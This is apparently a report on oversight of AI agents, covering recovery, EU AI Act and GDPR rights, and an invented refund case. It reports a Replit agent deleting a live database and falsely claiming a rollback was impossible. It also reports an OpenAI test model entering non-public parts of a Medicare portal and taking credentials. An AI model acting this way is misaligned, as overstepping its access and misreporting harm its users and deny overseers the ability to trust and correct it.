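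Other systems differ in how they find the compensating action. In SagaLLM, from 2025, a language model prepares compensating actions while building the workflow. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) argues that the model may hallucinate when matching an action to its compensation. STRATUS keeps a list of executed actions, and a separate undo agent reverts them when a measure of severity gets worse. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM and STRATUS and criticises them for letting people audit the recovery only after execution. POLAR works out the recovery steps before the action, so a reviewer can inspect them before approving it. A finance manager who sees that the only recovery step is "ask the customer to pay again" has a reason to read the batch more closely.

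### The Replit database

In July 2025, a Replit agent deleted records from the live database of Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr. The agent then wrongly said that a rollback was impossible, so a recoverable loss nearly became permanent. SFist (2025) reports that the agent had instructions to show all proposed changes before making them.

Lemkin tried a rollback despite the agent's report, and in posts reproduced by LatestLY he wrote that "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually. On either account, he got the data back because he didn't accept the agent's claim and a usable earlier version still existed. The Stack quotes Replit's documentation as saying that rollbacks cover database changes, so the agent's claim was easy to check.

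According to the same documentation, a rollback affects the whole development environment, including the user's own edits. The longer someone waits to restore a database this way, the more good work they lose with the bad, so finding a mistake early helps even when a full backup exists.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said afterwards that the company had separated its development and production databases, improved its rollback systems and started building a planning-only mode for the agent. The separation probably matters most, because an agent working on a development database can destroy it without touching live records.

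### The Medicare portal

A backup is no help when an agent has read something it shouldn't have. In June 2026, OpenAI was training and testing an internal model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces the company's account of what followed. The model was supposed to use published statistics, but it found a way into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. There it ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files. OpenAI says the model didn't access individual patients' records.

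The access happened on June 19, Australian time. OpenAI discovered it more than seven weeks later, on August 11, while reviewing old runs because its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's systems had not detected it.

OpenAI then took another 30 days to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports, from documents tabled in parliament, that the company emailed a mailbox for security tips from the public on September 10. Staff found the message the next afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on September 15. During those 30 days, someone else could have found and used the same way into a government server, and the agency had no warning of it.

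The late discovery also made it harder to establish what had happened. OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but said in its September 29 statement that the model had retrieved some. An agency that relied on the email might have left those credentials in use.

Services Australia could close the vulnerability, replace credentials and delete the files the model had written, but it couldn't make the internal files private again. The damage seems limited because the portal held aggregate statistics, not because of the agency's response.

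OpenAI has since begun monitoring its tests in real time, with an alarm for unexpected internet use. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee that this had allowed the company to report another improper access to the New South Wales government within 48 hours. That is a large improvement on the previous 12 weeks, though it is the company's own account of one case.

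### The order of response

Suppose the wholesaler sends its 460 refunds in two halves, and the employee notices the misreading after the first 230 have gone out. They include 24 repeat orders, so the company has wrongly paid 840 dollars. It should respond in this order:

1. Stop the batch at the gateway. Save the logs, and check the provider's records for refunds that were already on their way.
2. Revoke the credentials of the agent and its sub-agents, so that none of them can continue by another route. If the agent read any passwords or keys it had no right to, replace those too.
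3. Find the actions that depended on the mistake. Here these are the 24 refunds, the apology emails to the same customers, the entries in the company's accounts and the agent's saved rule.
4. Repair what is repairable. Staff correct the accounts and decide whether to ask the 24 customers to pay again. If half of them do, the company recovers 420 dollars, and it may prefer to keep their goodwill. A person should check the list first, because a careless repair could demand money from the other 206 customers, who really had paid twice.
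5. Tell those affected. Each of the 24 customers needs one message that explains the mistake and what, if anything, they have to do.
6. Correct the interpretation wherever the agent stored or passed it on, then ask finance to approve the 206 correct refunds that remain.

The fifth step sometimes has to come much sooner. The wholesaler can repair its own accounts before it writes to anyone, but only Services Australia could repair its portal, and it couldn't start until it knew about the problem. When the affected party has to make the repair or could protect itself, the company should send a first notice as soon as it has stopped the agent, to someone who can act on it that day. The notice should say which facts are still uncertain, and the company should correct it as it learns more.

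## Who is responsible, and what rights the law gives to object

The mistaken refunds in the invented wholesaler case cost the company money, but each of the 48 customers gained 35 dollars. When an agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer bears the loss and may never learn that an agent was involved.

Suppose the wholesaler saves the employee's definition of a double charge, which is two settled charges for one order. The following month, a website fault splits one customer's purchase into two orders and charges him 35 dollars for each. When he complains, the agent finds two order numbers, so it leaves him out of the next batch. The finance manager approves the batch, and the agent sends the customer a polite refusal.

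### Three people and one refused refund

| Person | Part in the decision | What they want | What they can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Gave the task | Refunds that follow her definition | Her request and the agent's report |
| Finance manager | Approved the batch | No payments that the company doesn't owe | The approval request, which lists him among the pairs left out |
| Customer | None | His 35 dollars | His bank statement and the refusal |

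The employee and the manager both got what they wanted, so neither has a reason to look further. The customer does, and he knows that he bought only once, which would settle the matter. But he doesn't know that the decision depended on order numbers, so he doesn't know to mention his single purchase.

Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025), in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, write about public services, where people in his position face decisions on benefits and parking fines. They argue that information helps such people only if they can understand it and act on it. A refusal that reads "our system found no duplicate charge" doesn't help him do either. The wholesaler could write instead, "We found two separate orders. If you bought only once, reply to this message and a member of staff will check."

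The mandate also needs to give the customer a way to object and make someone responsible for answering him. At present, it lets the employee and the head of customer service object to a batch, but not the customer.

The customer's claim is against the wholesaler, because an agent can't owe anyone money. In 2024, Air Canada suggested to a tribunal in British Columbia that its website chatbot, which had misinformed a passenger about refunds on bereavement fares, was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. The ruling concerned a chatbot's advice and binds no court elsewhere, but it would be surprising if a company could escape a debt by blaming its own software. It is harder to say who inside the company, or among its suppliers, should answer for the mistake.

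### When an agent counts as high-risk

Most of the oversight duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" AI systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends on what it is used for, so an agent isn't high-risk just because it acts by itself.

An agent can count as high-risk in two ways. It may be a product covered by certain EU safety laws, such as a medical device, or a safety component of such a product. Or it may be used in an area listed in Annex III of the Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives employment, education, law enforcement, migration, essential services and the administration of justice as examples. An agent used in one of these areas can still be exempt from high-risk status if it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, unless it profiles people.

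The refund agent is therefore very unlikely to be high-risk, even if the wholesaler operates in the EU. An agent that ranked the wholesaler's job applicants or judged whether private individuals were creditworthy would be high-risk.

A general-purpose agent can become high-risk without any change to its software. If someone in the personnel department asked the refund agent to rank job applicants, the wholesaler would be using it for a high-risk purpose. The Act treats an organisation that changes a system's purpose in this way as its provider, with the heavier duties of a company that develops such systems. The wholesaler can guard against this by forbidding such tasks in the mandate and denying the agent access to applicants' files.

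The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026), the Omnibus did not change the substance of Annex III. It did clarify what a safety component is. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the text of the Omnibus in the Official Journal, a function that only assists users, saves time or automates work isn't a safety function. A component can still qualify as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property.

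Companies with borderline cases may have to wait for clearer advice. The European Commission published draft guidelines on classification in May 2026, and the final version is due by August 2027.

### What providers and deployers must do

The Act divides oversight between the provider and the deployer, which is the organisation that uses the system. *Article 14*, on the European Commission's website, is mainly a duty of design. The provider must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to:

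- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight measures to suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. It doesn't require a person to approve each action, and it sets no minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch. It prescribes a specific check only for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must each confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. But it does require that people can oversee the system "effectively", so a regulator could ask whether a design that almost never lets people catch an error meets the standard. Awareness of automation bias is a weaker safeguard, because a person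 can know about the bias and still click "approve".

*Article 26*, also on the Commission's site, sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. Employers must inform workers before using a high-risk system on them. Deployers must tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them.

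Many companies would struggle to prove that they comply. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* says that teams often point to an organisational chart, when the real evidence is a named reviewer, that person's power to decide, a trigger for stepping in, an escalation route and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

#### Dates after the Omnibus

Most of these duties don't apply yet. The Omnibus postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

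| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Support for staff's AI literacy (Article 4) | February 2, 2025, reworded on July 27, 2026 |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | August 2, 2026 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for Annex III uses | December 2, 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for products under EU safety laws | August 2, 2028 |

Article 4 covers every AI system, including the refund agent. It used to require companies to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among staff. Since the Omnibus, they only have to take measures to help staff develop it, and the law explicitly doesn't require them to guarantee any particular level.

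Systems already on the market get a further exemption. Under the transitional rules reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a high-risk system in use before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. The exemption also covers new copies of the same type and model if the design is unchanged. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not the design changes. An agent already screening job applicants in November 2027 could therefore keep running without the new oversight duties. Developers often replace an agent's underlying model, so how long the exemption lasts may depend on whether a new model counts as a significant design change.

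### The right to contest an automated decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

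This right differs from an approval before the agent acts. The finance manager reviews a batch for the company, usually without hearing from anyone in it. Under Article 22, someone at the company must review one person's case after hearing from that person.

Article 22 of the GDPR may not help the customer get his 35 dollars. The GDPR protects people, not companies, so it would not cover many of a wholesaler's customers. Even if he is a sole trader, a court might not consider the loss significant enough for Article 22 to apply. He could still demand the money under ordinary contract law. Article 22 would matter more if an agent refused him credit.

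#### Two rulings on credit scores

Both leading cases began with a credit score that had harmed someone. In SCHUFA, decided in December 2023, a German bank had refused a loan after receiving a score from the credit agency SCHUFA. The agency argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise, the applicant could have been unable to get an explanation from either company, because SCHUFA would not have counted as making the decision and the bank couldn't explain the score.

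BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a federation of consumer groups, describes the other case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An algorithm had judged a woman too financially unreliable for a small phone contract. When she asked how it had reached that judgment, the company refused to say, partly to protect trade secrets. The Court ruled that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles behind her own result.

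BEUC emphasises that the explanation is meant to let the person exercise other rights, including the right to contest. In the refund case, telling the customer "we treated your two charges as separate orders because they have different order numbers" would help them object, but describing the language model wouldn't.

#### Reviewers who approve everything

A company can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve every decision as a formality, because the decisions still count as "solely" automated. Under guidance that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, human oversight must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found the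 human involvement little more than symbolic.

SCHUFA supports the same conclusion, because the Court looked at how strongly the lender relied on the score. But the case involved two companies, so it doesn't settle how courts will treat an employee who approves proposals from her own company's agent.

A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that a review is meaningless. Better evidence would be whether the reviewer could open the underlying records, how long each decision took, and whether anyone had ever changed an outcome. A test with planted wrongful refusals would also help. If the finance manager approved almost all of them, the wholesaler would find it hard to call the review meaningful.

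If the manager does study each case, the decision is no longer solely automated, so the customer loses the right to contest it under Article 22. He could then have fewer rights against a careful reviewer who never heard his side than against a machine.

The GDPR may also change. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that lawmakers were still negotiating amendments to the GDPR as part of the wider legislative package.

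### The right to an explanation under the AI Act

The AI Act partly fills this gap. Under Article 86, a person can ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the deployer based the decision on the system's output, but the decision doesn't have to be solely automated, so the right can apply when a person made the final choice.

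The right in Article 86 covers only decisions involving systems that are high-risk under Annex III, excluding those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. AlgoSoc argues that this last condition may limit the right's practical effect because of the overlap with the GDPR. That seems right for fully automated decisions, but less so for decisions with a human reviewer, where Article 86 adds the most.

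Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation, but it doesn't oblige the deployer to reconsider the decision. BEUC wants people to be able to ask for an explanation first and then complain to a market surveillance authority, a national regulator that enforces the Act. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* says that anyone with grounds to think someone has broken the Act can file such a complaint. But the Future of Privacy Forum found that several countries hadn't yet appointed their authorities, so there may be nobody there to receive a complaint.

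Article 86 has formally applied since August 2, 2026, because it isn't in the three sections of the Act that the Omnibus postponed. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those don't apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before then.

### Official guidance

Several governments have published advice that deals with agents more directly than these laws do, but none of it gives customers an enforceable right.

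Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released a voluntary model governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's risks before deployment, keep people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls and help users take responsibility for how they use agents.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, which regulates banks, has a more detailed framework called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime. The Business Times describes it as guidance on how financial institutions can authorise an agent's actions, record them and escalate them for human review. The framework supplements the authority's guidelines on AI risk, which call for controls in proportion to a firm's exposure.

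In the United States, a centre within the standards agency NIST published a concept paper in February 2026 on identity and authorization for software and AI agents. The centre proposed a project to show how existing standards could be used to identify agents, control their access and log what they do, and asked for comments. A paper like this can shape later products and standards, but it imposes no duties.

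Guidance can also help companies interpret a binding law. For example, Spain's AI supervisor has issued a *Human oversight guideline* on Article 14. Ignoring the guideline wouldn't itself break the law, but a company would still have to meet Article 14 once it applies.

### Placing the blame on the reviewer

Laws and policies that require human oversight assume that the overseer can prevent harm. Critics argue that these requirements may instead excuse a badly designed system by giving it a powerless overseer.

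Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher who studied accidents involving automation, called such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, despite having had little control, which protects the technology's reputation.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies expect. He argues that the policies also do harm, because they make faulty algorithms look safe enough to use and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works.

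Passi and Singh apply Elish's idea to agents. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it assured users that "you're always in control" because they could interrupt the agent and it would ask before taking consequential actions. Passi and Singh object that this makes users responsible without giving them what they need to supervise. Users live with an agent's failures even though its builders decide how it works and what it shows.

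In the refund case, for example, if the finance manager did no better than Anthropic's testers, they would approve about six in seven mistaken batches. The wholesaler could predict that before the first batch ran. If it disciplined the manager for approving a bad batch, it would be punishing one person for a result that its own process made likely.

#### When named responsibility can work

The counterargument is that somebody has to be responsible, and a named person with time, training and the power to refuse is better than nobody. Article 26 reflects this view by requiring that the appointed person have competence, authority and support. Passi and Singh don't reject it. They want organisations to specify who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials, demand a rerun or contest a result, and to count these duties as part of the job instead of adding them to a full workload.

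There is some evidence that being accountable makes people more careful. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), a laboratory experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, participants worked with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Those held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of automation bias than the others. The experiment is old and didn't involve AI agents or long queues of approvals.

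In a more recent example, researchers in the biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed caught an agent using one fly to stand for a whole group. They caught it because they had the records, expertise and time to check its method, and no deadline forced them to accept the answer. They were also there to evaluate agents, which is rarely a finance manager's job.

Neither example shows how much a named reviewer reduces harm in an ordinary company. The critics' evidence that unsupported reviewers fail is stronger than their opponents' evidence that supported reviewers succeed, so Green's demand for evidence in advance is reasonable. A company can meet it by measuring what share of errors its reviewers catch before relying on them.

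Each party should be responsible for what it could control. The employee can be held responsible for what she meant. The manager can be held responsible for overlooking something the approval request showed clearly, if there was time to read it. The agent's supplier should be responsible for incorrect logs or a broken stop button. The wholesaler remains responsible to the customer for all of it. It also chose the workload and the saved rule, and decided to use an agent.

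### Records for a later dispute

The customer can contest the refusal only if the wholesaler can reconstruct it. The approval record covers the refunds that went out, but his case is about one that didn't. A record that would let someone settle his dispute should hold:

- the outcome for him, including the fact that the agent considered his charges and left them out
- the data it used about him, and the time it read them
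- the selection rule in force, who confirmed it and when
- the versions of the model, its instructions and its tools
- what the agent decided and what a person decided
- who approved the batch, what they saw and whether they could have refused
- his objection, the answer, the reason for it and the name of whoever gave it
- any correction, and whether the company checked for others with the same problem

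Staff must also be able to search these records by customer. If they can search only by batch, they may never find a customer the agent left out of every batch.

Some of this information may be on a supplier's computers. Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but only those under their control. Passi and Singh therefore recommend that organisations secure access to logs, independent assessment and clear retention periods before they adopt an agent, so that an investigation doesn't depend on the supplier's goodwill. They would also count a flawed method as a reportable incident even without a break-in, so the fault that split the customer's order would qualify.

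#### Privacy and retention

Keeping everything forever would make disputes easier to settle, but it would create a large store of personal data that someone could steal or misuse. An agent's trace might include the text of other customers' complaints, their purchases and their bank details. The GDPR requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and keep it no longer than necessary. Data protection law still applies under the amended AI Act, and the Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs does not apply where that law provides otherwise.

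Six months can also be too short. The customer might notice the second charge only when he prepares his annual accounts, and the time limit for a contract claim often runs for years. If the wholesaler had deleted everything by then, it would have nothing to check the customer's bank statement against.

A sensible compromise would be for the wholesaler to delete the full trace after six months and keep a short record of each decision until the customer can no longer bring a claim. If he objects before these records are deleted, the wholesaler should keep everything that concerns his case. Only the staff who handle disputes should have access, and his copy should include his own charges but not those of the other people in the batch.

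The short record has to be specific enough for the customer to challenge. "Refund refused, no duplicate found" would comply with a retention policy, but he couldn't learn from it why the charges weren't counted as duplicates. "Two charges of 35 dollars, treated as separate orders because the order numbers differ" takes one more line, and he can answer it by showing that he received only one parcel.
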